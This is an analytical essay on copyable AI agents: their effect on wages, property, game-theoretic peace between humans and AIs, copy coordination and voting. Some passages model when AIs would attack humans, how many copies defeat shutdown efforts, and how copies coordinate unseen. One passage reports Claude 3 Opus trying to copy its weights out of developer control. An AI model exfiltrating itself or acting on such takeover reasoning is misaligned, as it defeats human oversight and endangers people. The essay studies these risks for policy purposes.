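Suppose that humans and copies do every job equally well. Total output Y depends on the number of workers L and on a resource R, such as land, that nobody can make more of:

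Y = A · R^a · L^(1−a).

Here A stands for the level of technology, and a is the share of income that goes to R's owners as rent. In a competitive market, employers pay a worker what one more worker would add to output:

wage = (1−a) · A · (R/L)^a.

As L grows, each worker has less of R to work with, so the wage falls. Setting the wage equal to the running cost c gives the number of workers at which copying stops:

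L = R · [(1−a) · A/c]^(1/a).

If a is 0.3, halving c multiplies the number of workers by 2^(1/0.3), or about ten. Ten times as many workers at half the wage earn five times as much in total. Rents also rise fivefold, because owners always receive 30 per cent of output.

Suppose that 100 million people earn $70,000 each before anyone makes copies:

| Running cost of a copy | Workers, human and AI | Wage | Total output | Rents |
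|---|---|---|---|---|
| No copies yet | 100 million | $70,000 | $10 trillion | $3 trillion |
| $35,000 | 1 billion | $35,000 | $50 trillion | $15 trillion |
| $17,500 | 10 billion | $17,500 | $254 trillion | $76 trillion |

When a copy costs $17,500 a year, output is 25 times as large as before, but a human worker earns a quarter of the old wage. How people fare depends on what they own. If the 100 million workers own equal shares of R, each one's income rises from $100,000 to about $780,000, nearly all of it rent. A worker with 7 per cent of an equal share breaks even. The income of a worker who owns no share falls from $70,000 to $17,500.

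The copies may not like the result either. In a mailing-list discussion in 2000, Hal Finney objected that each upload's decision to copy itself can hurt the others by driving down wages. In the model, a new copy reduces the other workers' combined pay by 30 per cent of its own wage, and the money goes to R's owners. As with equal payments, a single copy family that supplied nearly all labour would do best to stop copying early, while the wage was still about 43 per cent above the running cost. It could keep the wage there only if no rival family undercut it.

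### Hanson's and Korinek's versions

Hanson concluded in 1994 that competition among copies would push the wages of uploads down to their running costs. In his example of the contract lawyer, wages fall even if only a few people are willing to be copied, as long as there are too many of them to agree to keep wages high. Their copies can also borrow money to train for other professions, so wages fall there too, although this takes longer to affect jobs that need a human body.

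Human workers avoided this outcome because economies grew faster than populations did, but uploads could multiply as fast as factories built their hardware. When a correspondent asked in 2000 whether the price of labour would then fall to the cost of hardware and energy, Hanson agreed that it would "once there is enough competitive entry".

In Hanson's formal model, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), wages might rise for a long time before they fall, because computers that do only a few jobs make the remaining human work more valuable. Once computers can do most jobs, wages fall about as fast as computer prices. If those prices halve every two years, so do wages, possibly until they no longer cover what a human needs to live. Meanwhile, under assumptions that Hanson calls conservative, the doubling time of world output shrinks from 16 years to 18 months.

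The change could be quick. In one version of the model, humans' advantage over computers is three times as great in jobs that are fairly hard to automate as in fairly easy ones. If computer prices kept halving every two years and output per person grew by 22 per cent a year, machines could go from doing a quarter of all jobs to three quarters in four years. Rising wages today are therefore weak evidence about wages after full automation.

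Forecasts for the next few years show a much smaller effect. In the most extreme case in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, output is 32 per cent higher by 2030 and pay in cognitive occupations is 11.5 per cent lower than it would have been without AI. Wages in other occupations grow faster than they would have without AI.

In *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (2018), the economist Anton Korinek treats machines as participants in the economy instead of as tools. In his model, humans and machines both absorb resources, supply labour and grow in number when they receive more than they need to maintain themselves. His production function is almost the same as the one above. Korinek argues that such an economy would not need human customers, since machines could produce entirely for other machines.

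He finds that, as machines become more productive, human wages and numbers shrink toward zero unless at least one of these conditions holds:

- Humans keep all income from the fixed resources, which Korinek equates with AIs having no property rights.
- AIs have no use for any of the fixed resources that go into making what humans consume.
- AIs need some product that only human labour can make.

The first condition could hold even under the coexistence proposal, which would give AIs property rights. Korinek notes that the condition could also describe machines that are "emancipated but broke". They would keep their wages and have the legal right to own land, but their wages would just cover their upkeep. They couldn't afford any land, and humans would own all of it.

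This is more plausible after wages have fallen than before. In the earlier example of self-financed copying, an agent earned $40,000 a year above its running cost. Agents earning that much could buy land as well as hardware, and they would still own the land after their wages fell. How much humans own in the long run would therefore depend heavily on who bought what during the early, profitable years.

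### Whether a fixed resource would hold back wages

The result depends on R being fixed and important. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Trammell explains that if people could expand everything used in production, adding robots would be like adding people. Owners would build more factories and tools to match, and wages would not have to fall. He thinks the effect of fixed resources is probably weak now, because natural resources account for only a small share of income.

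In the model, a smaller share makes wages fall much more slowly as the workforce grows. Halving the wage takes ten times as many workers if a is 0.3, and about a million times as many if a is 0.05. Even if the workforce doubled every six months, the wage would take ten years to halve at the smaller share, compared with twenty months at the larger one.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, argues that AI would raise total wages if computing power and human skill were the only scarce resources. A person's wage would settle at the value of the computing power needed to do the same work. This could be a good wage, because that computing power could produce something valuable elsewhere. However, the wage would stop growing while computing power kept expanding, so labour's share of total income would shrink toward zero.

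To show that total wages do not fall, Restrepo imagines sending a small, representative group of workers to a zone without AI, where they work as people did before AI. If they produced more there than they earned outside, moving them would increase total output. That cannot happen in an economy that already uses its workers efficiently, so the group must earn at least as much outside the zone as people earned before AI.

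Restrepo acknowledges that this proof fails if the zone has to compete for other finite resources. In the last row of the table, a zone with 1 per cent of the original workers and 1 per cent of the land would produce $100 billion a year, but the same land would rent for about $760 billion outside the zone.

Wages can also fall when no resource is in fixed supply. Trammell gives a model in which investors choose between equipment that helps human workers and equipment that produces on its own. If a truck for a human driver returns 10 per cent a year and a server returns 30 per cent, investors will buy servers and stop replacing trucks until the remaining trucks earn 30 per cent too. With fewer trucks to drive, drivers earn less. Faster improvement in the tools that people use would offset some or all of this loss.

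Matthew Barnett, who favours legal freedom for AIs, expects human wages to fall eventually. In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), he suggests that factories and railways might be the limiting resource at first, because they grow more slowly than the supply of computing power, which doubles every few years. New technology could raise wages in the meantime, but not forever, he argues. Productivity growth of 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per worker by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. When progress slows, land and energy become the limits, and an AI may need less of them than a human.

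Barnett guesses that human wages have a one-in-three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two-in-three chance within 100. In the discussion of Trammell's post, he points out that he and Trammell agree almost completely about the conditions that would make wages fall. Barnett thinks those conditions are fairly plausible in the long run, while Trammell's post focuses on what each assumption implies.

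Both sides accept that free copying ties the wage to the running cost, but they disagree about how much that wage will buy. If chips have many valuable uses, renting one is expensive, and a person who does the same work instead earns well. If hardware is cheap and land is scarce, the wage may not pay for food. The model leaves out any rise in the running cost, c, as copies bid up the price of energy. Such a rise would slow the growth in the number of copies but also make energy more expensive for people.

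### Selection for copying

Competition also affects which agents survive. Suppose the wage is $17,500 a year and a copy can run on $17,000. If each copy in a family spends $1,000 a year on its own projects, the family cannot replace all its hardware as it wears out, and its numbers shrink. A family that spends nothing on them has $500 per copy left over each year for expansion. Eventually it will make up most of the population, even if no one wanted that outcome.

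Hanson expects selection to work against families that copy too eagerly as well as those that copy too little. A family whose copies cannot pay for themselves grows quickly at first and then runs out of money. The families with the highest long-term return do best, whether they spend their money on copies, training or even leisure that makes them more productive. Hanson thinks they would give up any "frills" that did not pay for themselves.

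He also expects attitudes to death to change. Suppose a copy costs $20,000 to set up and has a one-in-ten chance of earning $300,000, but otherwise runs out of money and has to stop. A family that makes a hundred such copies spends $2 million and can expect to earn about $3 million. Families that regard the end of a failed copy as a death may refuse to make such copies, while those that regard it as the loss of a few weeks' memories will make them and grow faster.

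Agents don't have to value copies for their own sake. An agent that wants to discover prime numbers might reinvest everything for years so that it can search faster later. In his model, Korinek treats maximising an agent's satisfaction and maximising the growth of its kind as equivalent descriptions of its behaviour. Selection also works faster on copies than on people, because copies inherit goals exactly.

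This argument rests on theory and on an analogy with biological evolution, since no population of self-supporting agents exists to test it. It is strongest when wages are close to the running cost. While copies earn large surpluses, a family can spend freely on things other than copying and still grow, although its share of the population will fall. Selection would continue even if the agents were owned, because owners who reinvested more of their profits in copies would come to control more of the workforce.

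### Comparative advantage among copied workers

Salib and Goldstein reply that people could keep selling their labour even to AIs that did everything better. Their example is a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She still hires an accountant who takes an hour and charges $300, because doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. Similarly, an AI that wanted to find prime numbers might pay humans, perhaps with a vaccine formula, to maintain its servers so that it could spend more time on primes.

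The lawyer's time is expensive because there is only one of her. Suppose that she is software and a copy of her costs $20 an hour to run. A copy can do the tax return for $10, so the accountant cannot charge more than $10 for an hour's work. The lawyer's own time will not stay worth $1,000 an hour either, because copies will enter legal practice until fees approach $20. The accountant still has a comparative advantage in tax returns but earns a thirtieth of the old fee. Epoch AI points out that comparative advantage guarantees both sides a gain from trade, but not a wage that pays for food.

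Salib and Goldstein recognise that an AI that can copy itself is not short of time. They argue that something else, probably chips or energy, will limit it. Computing time spent on server maintenance would then be unavailable for work on prime numbers, so AIs would still have a reason to hire people. This holds only if the AI has very valuable uses for more of the limiting resource and human workers need relatively little of it.

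Chips and energy have very different effects on human workers. Suppose a copy does a day's work with 5 kilowatt-hours of energy and a human needs 20 a day, including food and heating:

| | Chips are scarce | Energy is scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a kilowatt-hour | $0.20 | $20 |
| Copy's chip rental per day | $100 | Almost nothing |
| Copy's total cost, and the most a human can earn | $101 | About $100 |
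| Cost of the human's energy | $4 | $400 |

When chips are scarce, hiring a human frees a valuable chip for other work, and the human can live well on the wage. When energy is scarce, the wage buys only about as much energy as a copy would have used, however high the price of energy rises. A human who needs four times as much cannot live on it. Salib and Goldstein accept that their case for peaceful trade fails when energy is scarce.

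The opportunity cost on which their reply depends therefore remains, but copying shifts it from an agent's time to the resources needed to run another copy. The lawyer's copies cost only $20 an hour because the example assumed plentiful chips. If no more chips were available, competition would push chip rents up toward whatever a copy could earn, and the accountant's pay would rise with them.

A shortage of chips is unlikely to last indefinitely, because high rents encourage manufacturers to build more. Each new chip needs electricity, which people use too. A reader of Salib and Goldstein's summary on the discussion site LessWrong argued that computing power and energy were a poor basis for long-term hopes, since AIs would quickly make their hardware more efficient. But greater efficiency might not end an energy shortage. In the model, halving the running cost multiplies the number of copies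 by ten, so if energy made up the whole running cost, total energy use would rise fivefold.

Restrepo raises another difficulty. Suppose humans do all the server maintenance while AIs do everything else. If the number of servers grows a thousandfold and the number of people barely changes, maintenance will hold back the whole economy unless AIs do most of it themselves, even if humans have a comparative advantage in it. Human pay will then be limited to the cost of having an AI do the same work. Humans can keep some jobs to themselves, but only jobs that don't have to expand for the economy to grow.

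Salib and Goldstein do not claim that human labour will certainly stay valuable. Their argument is most convincing while chips are scarce and energy is fairly cheap. Korinek's long-run condition is stricter, because it requires AIs to have no use for the resources people live on. Land can hold either crops or data centres, so his condition could fail even while a chip shortage keeps wages high.

### People who own capital

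If wages collapse, people can still live on what they own. In his 1994 essay, Hanson expects people with diversified investments to grow richer without working, and in his 2001 model, human incomes can rise rapidly if humans keep a fixed share of capital. He advises readers to buy shares and property and, if possible, to trade part of their future wages for other assets. Workers would have to make that trade early, because investors who expected wages to collapse would pay very little for a share of them.

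Some kinds of capital would protect their owners better than others. In the model, only owners of the fixed resource collect rents. A chip that anyone can manufacture earns just enough to pay for itself. The economist Brian Albrecht adds in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that fast progress makes last year's AI obsolete, which reduces the return on owning it. Land, energy sources and shares in companies that control them would probably be safer than servers.

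People would also have to save enough to keep their share of wealth. Suppose humans own 99 per cent of all wealth and AIs own the rest. All assets return 20 per cent a year. AIs reinvest everything, while humans spend a quarter of their return, so human wealth grows by 15 per cent a year. After about 108 years, AIs would own more than half of all wealth. If humans spent half their return, it would take about 53 years. In both cases humans would be much richer, as long as the returns held up, but they would have less and less influence over the economy. Hanson describes the descendants of people who choose not to copy themselves as "a rich but marginalized lineage". Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, expect full automation to increase inequality among humans for a similar reason, as the heirs of the most patient investors pull ahead.

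Owners may not receive everything their property earns. Korinek suggests that sufficiently intelligent machines could collect "agency rents", the gains managers can keep when owners cannot supervise them closely. A person whose investments depend on AI managers might hold shares in profitable companies and still receive little from them.

Ownership also protects people only if AIs respect it. Unlike Salib and Goldstein's case for AI property rights, Guive Assadi's assumes that humans may have no useful work to sell. In his interview with Filan, Assadi asks why the other 49 American states do not amend the constitution and divide up Alaska's property, worth about $1 trillion. One reason is that the residents of every other state would fear being next, and people who fear losing their property stop investing in it. After the Bolsheviks confiscated most land and factories in Russia, he says,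 industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so the confiscations do not explain the whole collapse.

Filan objects that Alaskans do useful work and are much like other Americans, and argues that AIs could take property only from those who produced nothing, which would give productive AIs no reason to worry. Assadi replies that productive AIs will expect better ones to make them obsolete one day, and will want to keep their savings when that happens. He also asks why humans couldn't avoid obsolescence through constant upgrades if AIs could. Filan thinks AIs would be easier to upgrade, since researchers can inspect their workings and record how they were trained.

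Assadi's argument is strongest when there are many kinds of AI at different levels of ability, all unsure of their future. Copying could leave only a few kinds. Hanson suggests that billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost all jobs. If one copy family dominated the economy and its members expected to upgrade together, they would have little reason to fear a rule that disadvantaged obsolete owners. Assadi's case would be stronger if unrelated new versions frequently replaced old ones, provided the old versions owned something.

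People might also want more practical control over their property. Trammell and Ho discuss giving citizens both shares in productive equipment and "kill switches" that could shut it down, which would replace some of the bargaining power workers now have when they strike. They warn that the switches would be very risky if badly designed, and offer the idea mainly to show how far control over capital could go.

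### People who own nothing

A person without capital faces higher prices as well as lower wages. In the last row of the table, rents are 25 times as high as before. A plot of land that used to rent for $2,000 a year now rents for about $51,000, almost three times the annual wage. Salib and Goldstein expect humans to go on hiring one another for work that AIs are too busy to do, but those workers would still have to pay for food and housing.

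Demand for human company could help workers more. Hanson points out that people may pay extra for a service because a human provides it. If buyers spent 5 per cent of the $254 trillion output on services that only humans could provide, each of the 100 million human workers would earn about $127,000, well above the original wage. Restrepo doubts that there are many such services. He asks whether a patient would insist on a human therapist if an AI never tired, knew the patient perfectly and was available at any hour. If enough computing power can replace the human, its cost limits the human's pay.

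Most of those willing to pay for having a human do the work would presumably be human, so humans who own nothing would depend partly on how much other humans own. If AIs came to own most of the land, income from such work would shrink, unless AIs trained on human writing also preferred human workers for some tasks, a possibility that Salib and Goldstein call speculative.

People without property would need charity or public support, such as a basic income. Hanson would tax uploads and their copies rather than ban them, and give the money to those who lose out. In the example, a tax of $3,500 a year on each copy would raise about $19 trillion, or $190,000 for each of the 100 million human workers. It would also cut the number of workers by almost half and cost landowners about $26 trillion in rent. A 25 per cent tax on rents would raise the same amount without reducing output, because taxing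 land does not reduce the amount of land.

Either tax could support everyone who had lost a living wage, if those who controlled the resources allowed a government to collect it. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that replacing human labour with AI weakens society's incentive to care about people, because states and companies no longer depend on their work.

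## How growing numbers of copies change the incentive to keep the peace

People who live on what they own need AIs to respect their property. Under the coexistence proposal, AIs would do so because they would gain more from peace than from war. Salib and Goldstein support this claim with a model from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. The model's payoffs depend on each side's strength, which copying could change quickly.

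### The payoffs from attack, restraint and trade

The model has two players, humans and AIs. Each can leave the other alone or attack, which means trying to disempower the other side for good. For humans, an attack could be as simple as shutting an AI down or retraining it. The payoffs measure how far each side achieves its goals:

| | AIs attack | AIs leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
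| Humans leave AIs alone | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

These payoffs put the two sides in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both end up with 1,000 when they could have had 3,000. Salib and Goldstein chose the numbers for illustration, but their order matters. It reflects the assumptions that the winner takes the loser's resources, that fighting destroys some of those resources, and that attacking is better than defending.

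Private-law rights let the two sides trade. A round of trade earns each side only 3, but they can keep trading, whereas an attack ends the game. After 1,667 rounds, each side has earned 5,001, slightly more than it could have gained from a surprise attack.

This calculation values a payoff in the distant future as highly as one today. Salib and Goldstein say in a footnote that discounting the future would generally just mean that trade needed more rounds to come out ahead. That is true only if the discount is very small. If each round is worth a fraction d of the one before, trade that never ends is worth

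3 + 3d + 3d² + … = 3 ÷ (1 − d).

Endless trade is worth more than the 5,000 from a surprise attack only if each side discounts the future by less than 0.06 per cent a round. At 0.05 per cent, trade overtakes attack after about 3,600 rounds. At 0.1 per cent, it never does, because even endless trade is worth only 3,000. If a round lasts a day, 0.06 per cent is about 20 per cent a year, so even fairly impatient players would keep trading. If a round lasts a year, almost any impatience makes attack the better choice.

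The risk that trade will break down has the same effect as impatience. A known end date weakens the incentive to keep the peace even more. Suppose rounds last a day and humans expect AIs to be able to attack safely in 1,000 days. Trade until then is worth at most 3,000 to humans, so they would do better to attack now. AIs can work this out too, which gives them a reason to attack first. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their result requires a game with no fixed number of rounds.

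Even when trade is worth more than 5,000, peace is not guaranteed. The solved game has two equilibria, outcomes in which neither side can gain by changing only its own choice. If AIs trade, humans do best to trade. If AIs attack, humans get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading. Salib and Goldstein expect both sides to prefer trade because it pays so much more, but each side also needs some confidence in the other. If trade is worth V and a side believes the other will trade with probability q, it should trade only if

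qV > 5,000q + 1,000(1 − q).

When trade is worth 5,001, each side has to be 99.9 per cent sure that the other will keep the peace. At 6,000, which takes 2,000 rounds without discounting, any chance above 50 per cent is enough, and at 10,000 a chance of about 17 per cent is enough. Salib and Goldstein favour granting rights early partly for this reason. If people started trading with AIs while still able to dominate them, the AIs would have less reason to fear an attack later.

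### The safety argument against a right to replicate

Salib and Goldstein oppose giving AIs a legal right to copy themselves without permission. The US Supreme Court has called reproduction "one of the basic civil rights of man", but the time and effort of raising children limit how fast people reproduce. AIs with the same right could soon outnumber humans by orders of magnitude. If the copies could coordinate easily, private-law rights might no longer give them a reason to keep the peace.

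Larger numbers would help AIs in a conflict because more copies can do more work, including designing weapons and breaking into computers, and are harder to shut down. Suppose humans have a 95 per cent chance of disabling the copies in any one data centre. If each attempt succeeds or fails independently, humans have about a 60 per cent chance of disabling all the copies in ten data centres, but only a 0.6 per cent chance with a hundred. The attempts would not be fully independent, since copies share weaknesses and one flaw might disable them all. But if any single copy can fulfil the family's goal, the family could lose 99 of the hundred data centres and still continue from the last.

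Copying can also make peace more valuable. If 1,667 copies each made one deal worth 3 in a day, the deals would total 5,001. But each deal requires a person with something to sell, and the number of people hardly changes. Once copies are doing all the business that people can offer, further copies add to the AIs' strength without adding much to the gains from trade.

In his interview with Salib, Filan points out that a side that knows it can win a war is no longer in a prisoner's dilemma. Salib agrees, as long as winning would also do that side little harm, since a ruinous victory could be worse than never fighting.

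Salib and Goldstein accept that private-law rights would increase the danger if a moderately powerful AI used them to become so strong that it neither feared humans nor gained from trading with them. Earning money and renting hardware to run more copies of itself may be one of the easiest ways to do this. Salib and Goldstein reply that, in their model, a moderately powerful AI without rights would attack anyway, so at worst rights delay the conflict. But they concede that humans might have won the earlier war and would have no hope of winning the later one.

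They also oppose broad privacy rights for AIs, because wars are more likely when the two sides disagree about who would win, and secret copies could cause such a disagreement. Humans who believed they faced a thousand copies might refuse terms they would have accepted if they had known there were a million.

### Bargaining with a side that is growing stronger

Another example in the article shows why the growth itself can cause a war. Humans and AIs are dividing resources worth 100. A war would destroy 20 per cent of them, and each side has an even chance of winning the remaining 80, so fighting is worth 40 to each on average. Both sides therefore do better under any peaceful division that gives each more than 40.

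Now suppose that copying will raise the AIs' chance of winning to 90 per cent. Fighting will then be worth 72 to them, so they will accept nothing less, which leaves at most 28 for humans. Humans will take the 28, because fighting would then be worth only 8 to them. But if humans see the change coming, they have a reason to attack before the copies multiply, because they can expect 40 from fighting now and at most 28 from waiting.

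AIs could promise to leave humans more than 28. Keeping that promise would avoid the war and benefit both sides, but humans could not rely on it, because AIs would gain by breaking it once they were strong enough. International relations scholars call this a commitment problem. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), which Salib and Goldstein cite, uses it to explain preventive wars, in which a declining state attacks because its rising rival cannot commit to not exploiting its future strength. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) shows that large, rapid shifts in power lie behind several kinds of war that scholars had explained separately.

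Trade can solve the problem if it creates enough wealth. How much it must create depends on whether the winner of a later war could seize the gains:

| AIs' later chance of winning | What war would be worth to AIs | Most that humans could be promised | Growth needed if the winner could seize the gains | Growth needed if war would destroy the gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 60 | None | None |
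| 75% | 60 | 40 | None | None |
| 90% | 72 | 28 | 43% | 12% |
| 99% | 79 | 21 | 92% | 19% |

If AIs have a 90 per cent chance of winning, trade has to raise the total from 100 to more than 143 for the humans' 28 per cent to be worth more than 40. This assumes that a war would still destroy only a fifth of the total. Salib and Goldstein argue that war would also destroy the gains from trade, by killing the workers and ruining the resources that produce them. If it destroyed all of those gains, AIs would still expect only 72 from fighting, and a total of just over 112 would be enough to leave humans with more than 40.

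At 3 per cent growth a year, the total would take about twelve years to grow by 43 per cent and about four to grow by 12 per cent. An economy full of AI workers might grow much faster, but the number of copies could grow faster still, so the balance of power could shift before trade had produced much. A slow shift is less dangerous, partly because humans would enjoy years of peace before they had to accept a smaller share, a benefit the example leaves out.

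Salib and Goldstein call this danger the Thucydides Trap, after the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of Athens's growing power. They use it to argue against giving AIs only a right not to be switched off, and say that contracts avoid the trap because both sides gain from them. The table suggests a weaker conclusion. Gains from trade can outweigh a moderate shift in power but perhaps not a large one, and a large shift is likely without limits on copying.

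The evidence that trade promotes peace is fairly good. Salib and Goldstein cite a 1999 review that counted about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But neither side in these cases could multiply its numbers a thousandfold in a few years. The countries that fought the First World War had traded heavily with one another, and Salib and Goldstein list it among the wars that fear of a rising power arguably caused.

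AIs can face the same pressure when they expect to become weaker. If a copy family holds half of all resources but expects a newer model to displace it next year, it may prefer to fight while it still can. Rapid turnover of models could therefore threaten the peace even if the total number of AIs stayed the same.

### Whether copies would act as one bloc

All these calculations treat AIs as a single player. Salib and Goldstein think this may be accurate for the first human-level AI, because its copies might share a goal and its existence might discourage investment in rivals. If copies compete with one another, a million of them could be much less dangerous than a million acting together.

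*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested how nine language models treat agents similar to themselves in a single round of a prisoner's dilemma. If both players cooperated, they got 2 points each, and if both defected, they got 1 each. If only one defected, it got 3 and the other got nothing. Each model was prompted to maximise its own points and was given a figure, from 0 to 100 per cent, for how similar the other player's decision-making was to its own.

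When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six of the nine models switched fully to cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent similarity, and always cooperated at 100 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70 per cent of trials at 80 per cent similarity, but never at 100 per cent. In a later version that named a test as the source of the similarity figure, Haiku's cooperation rose steadily with similarity.

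The models that cooperated mostly did so out of self-interest. Suppose both players are cooperating and one considers defecting. If there is a probability b that a similar player will switch too, defecting earns an average of

b × 1 + (1 − b) × 3 = 3 − 2b.

When b is above one half, this is less than the 2 points from cooperating. An exact copy would always switch too, so defecting would earn only 1 point. Evidential decision theorists accept this reasoning because one's own choice is evidence of what the copy will choose, but causal decision theorists reject it because one's choice does not cause the copy's. GPT-5.4 mini tended to follow the causal view. Kundu and colleagues cite tests by Anthropic in which more capable models leaned further toward the evidential view, so later models may cooperate more easily with their copies.

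The result also weakens an earlier reason to expect conflict within a copy family. Two copies can be rivals if each copy's goal refers to that copy, as the instruction to maximise its own points does. Most of the models given that instruction still cooperated once the prompt described the other player as similar enough.

Copies can also coordinate without communicating. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave people and 16 language models open-ended prompts, such as naming a city or a letter of the alphabet. When the researchers rewarded matching answers, two instances of the same model agreed 72 per cent of the time, while two people did so 31 per cent of the time. Two instances can agree that often only if, on average, at least 72 per cent of all instances choose the most popular answer. A large family of copies might therefore settle on the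 same day to act even if its members could not contact one another.

When the researchers rewarded different answers, instances of the same model still matched 27 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for people. Copies that tried to hide separately might choose the same places, so finding one would make others easier to find. Ballestero and colleagues reduced the matching by telling a model to list many possible answers and pick one at random. Telling the models they were paired with an identical copy made little difference.

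Results are less consistent for larger groups and repeated games. Kundu and colleagues found that similarity produced much less cooperation with more than two players. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, had four instances of one model play 20 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, an instance received 10 points and chose how many to put into a shared pot, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. The group earned the most if every instance gave all its points, but each instance earned the most for itself by giving none.

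Long and Teplica ran 50 games for each model and set of instructions, telling the instances that they were playing against either their own model or another AI agent. When Claude Sonnet 4 had instructions to put the common good first, it contributed as many as 2.5 more points per round if it was told it was playing against itself. A Llama 4 model with instructions to be selfish contributed less and stopped sooner when told the same thing. The differences for GPT-4o were not statistically significant, but seven of the twelve comparisons across all four models were. These models are now old, and Long and Teplica warn against applying the results to real situations.

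Some agents fail to cooperate even when cooperating has no downside for them. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) analysed 8,807 private notes that agents wrote before acting, from 45 runs of a task where they lost nothing by helping others. In the models that did badly, the notes showed deliberate choices to withhold help or demand something in return. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) found that stronger models can make a group worse off when resources are scarce.

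None of these experiments gave copies a chance to act together against people, and most used small games with nothing real at stake. They show that shared weights alone do not make copies act as a bloc, since instructions and group size can change how copies behave. But many current models start cooperating after reading just one sentence about similarity, and copies with a common goal could also communicate. Safety planners could reasonably treat recent copies with the same instructions as one potential actor, and expect less unity from copies that have worked apart for years.

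### Conditions, defences and rival families

One response is to grant AIs private-law rights only if they accept limits on copying. If their numbers cannot rise suddenly, their chance of winning a conflict cannot rise suddenly for that reason, and humans have one less reason to strike first. Salib and Goldstein propose similar conditions, such as bans on buying weapons and on self-improvement without human oversight. AIs might also have to report how they use computing power and give regulators copies of their weights.

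They argue that the penalty for breaking such a rule should depend on how much the violation would help an AI become ungovernable, because often it will not yet have harmed anyone. Secret copying, for example, might raise the value of war to the AIs from 40 to 72 without doing any harm, so a fine equal to the harm done would be zero. Suppose that AIs hold 50 in peace and lose everything if humans catch them copying. They would gain on average by copying secretly unless the chance of getting caught was at least 31 per cent. The penalty also has to come early, while humans are still strong enough to impose it.

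Restricting AIs' right to copy themselves does not limit how many copies people make. A million instances that a developer starts to earn revenue could shift the balance of power as much as a million that an AI starts itself, if the instances share a goal and can escape the developer's control. The safety argument against a right to replicate is therefore also an argument for limiting how many copies human owners can make.

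Salib and Goldstein also suggest stronger human defences. A system for shutting down AIs worldwide would make an attack riskier even if it had only a moderate chance of working. Humans could also prepare to cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency. This would hurt AIs more than people, because most ordinary computing runs on other hardware. If such a threat meant that the AIs would lose half of what they value in a war instead of a fifth, war would be worth 45 to them even with a 90 per cent chance of winning. Humans could then keep up to 55.

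The threat would be particularly effective against copying, because every additional copy needs hardware. It would be weaker against AIs that had stockpiled chips or could make their own. A false alarm could also set the system off, and AIs that saw humans building it might attack before it was ready.

Human defences may not keep pace for long. In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) argues that threatening AIs with deletion can work only if humans keep a permanent advantage in information and physical power, which she thinks is impossible against systems that will surpass them in speed and intelligence. She cites a 2024 experiment in which Claude 3 Opus, given an opportunity, tried to copy its weights out of its developer's control in 35 to 80 per cent of trials in one setting. She proposes a social contract that would benefit both humans and AIs. But if AIs became strong enough to break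 it without penalty, humans would face the same commitment problem as in the bargaining example.

Rival copy families could help enforce a bargain that humans could not enforce alone. If ten equally strong families shared the world with humans, a family that attacked people would risk a response from the other nine. They might defend humans to protect their own trade, or because they feared being attacked next. Assadi's argument that AIs would respect human property relies on a similar fear.

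This protection depends on the families staying independent, and current models are fairly similar. Kundu and colleagues had five models from four developers judge one another's answers and reasoning, and the similarity scores were high on every test. The models then played a prisoner's dilemma using those scores, and in most versions they achieved between 55 and 73 per cent of the possible gain from cooperation. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated even when told that the score came from random coin tosses or dice rolls. Rival families might therefore find it easy to cooperate against humans, although the same readiness to trust could let one family deceive another.

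The families would also have to stay similar in size. If two families start at the same size, and one doubles every six months and the other every eight, the faster one will be 32 times as large after ten years. Each family would then have a reason to copy itself as fast as it could, if only to avoid falling behind. A limit on copying that applied to every family would slow this race and help preserve the balance.

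## Votes for copyable agents and why proposals leave them out

If every copy of an AI agent could vote, a family of copies could take control of a country by winning an election. Each new copy would dilute everyone else's vote, just as it would shrink everyone else's payment from a basic income. But a smaller payment still buys something, whereas a group that is always outvoted may get nothing.

### What an election would cost

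In the basic-income example, an idle copy cost $100 a year to run, or about 27 cents for election day. About 78,000 votes in three states decided the 2016 US presidential election. At that price, the losing side could have run enough copies to reverse the result for about $21,000. If copies had to run for seven years before they could vote, the cost would rise to about $55 million, still far less than either candidate's campaign spent.

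The other side could pay for copies too. If most people prefer candidate A, candidate B still wins when

B's spending − A's spending > cost of a copy × A's lead among human voters.

Suppose candidate A leads candidate B by 20 million human votes. B's backers have to outspend A's by $14 billion if a copy costs $700, but by only $140 million if it costs $7. The human lead therefore matters less as copies get cheaper. Shulman and Bostrom expect that if humans could duplicate themselves, they would change their constitutions to stop elections from going to whoever could afford the most "voting-clones".

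Copies could also outvote people even if nobody had made them for that purpose. With ten working copies per human, humans would have one vote in eleven. Shulman and Bostrom point out that democratic principles would then give digital minds control over public payments and the system of property rights. People who had lost their wages and lived on investments would need the copies' permission to keep those investments.

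### The right to copy and the right to vote

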